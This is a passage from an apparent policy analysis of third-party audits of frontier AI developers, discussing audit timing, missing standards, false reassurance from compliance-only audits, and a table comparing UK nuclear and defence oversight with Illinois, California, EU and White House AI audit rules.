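The outside review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about eleven months after the safety case did. Under an annual audit, a company that releases a model every three months would release three or four between reports, and any of them could have abilities that the auditor never considered.

Brundage and colleagues want to divide auditing work by how fast the subject of the audit changes. Auditors would periodically look closely at a company's management and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when any of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, if an auditor concluded that a model was safe partly because it had no access to the internet, that conclusion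 would lapse as soon as the company gave the model a web browser.

This would help with small changes, but for a model that could cause a catastrophe, it is better to wait. A nuclear licensee can't start a serious modification until ONR agrees. Illinois requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, including how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that involved none can still release its model. The companies choose their own release dates, so they are partly responsible for the shortage of time. A company that waited alone might lose customers to its rivals, which is a good reason to apply the same rule to all of them.

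### The lack of an agreed standard

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, its representative said there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a register without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. A supporter of the bill said at the same hearing that business would not work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

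The comparison with accounts helps the Chamber's case more than the supporter's, because financial auditors have detailed rules about what a company's accounts should contain. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these can cover how to gather evidence without setting how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. AB 1405 calls for recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

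Safety cases partly avoid this problem, because the developer has to justify its own methods. DeepMind's reviewers did their review without a detailed standard, although they had to choose their own definition of severe harm. The Illinois Act now defines catastrophic harm, but sets no limit on how likely that harm can be before a company must stop. Assessors could start work without detailed rules on testing, but they need that limit. A public body should set it, rather than the assessors or the companies, because the public would bear most of the harm.

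### False reassurance

An audit can make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Customers who see that a company passed its annual audit may assume that the auditor found its AI safe, when she found only that the company had followed its own framework. QinetiQ's approval similarly reassured the Ministry of Defence about the Nimrod.

California's laws require the state to publish statements that it does not endorse particular auditors or AI systems. Few customers will read these. The levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would be more useful, because they show how far the auditor relied on the company's word. A one-page list of what the auditor did not examine, published with every audit, would also help.

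An audit that checks only compliance may falsely reassure customers, which is a strong objection to it. The objection is weaker against a review of the safety argument itself, because the reviewer can reach a conclusion about whether the system is safe, which is what a worried customer cares about. An auditor who has checked only compliance should have to say so at the top of the published summary.

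### The rules compared

Under the UK nuclear and defence arrangements in the table, someone independent of the project normally has to judge whether the system is safe enough, although that person may work for or depend on the duty holder. Most of the new AI rules have stricter wording on independence but give the assessor an easier question to answer.

| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who may assess | Financial ties barred | Who sees the result |
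|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear licence conditions | Operations that may affect nuclear safety | Reviewers outside the project, who may be staff, then ONR for serious changes | No general bar for peer reviewers | The licensee, its safety committee and ONR |
| UK defence auditor | Some projects, depending on the equipment and risk | Usually an outside firm that the project team chooses | Depends on the contract, usually including ties to the project and its suppliers | The project's safety committee, and usually the contractor |
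| Illinois Act, from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | A competent third party that the developer chooses | A financial interest of either in the other, and fees that depend on results | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditors | Interests likely to impair independence, and jobs with the company during the audit | The company |
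| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | Organisations that the state designates | Fees that depend on results; other conflicts to be managed | No duty to publish individual assessments |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, with two exemptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Evaluators must be independent | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
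| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | An independent auditor or evaluator | None named | A committee of the company's board |
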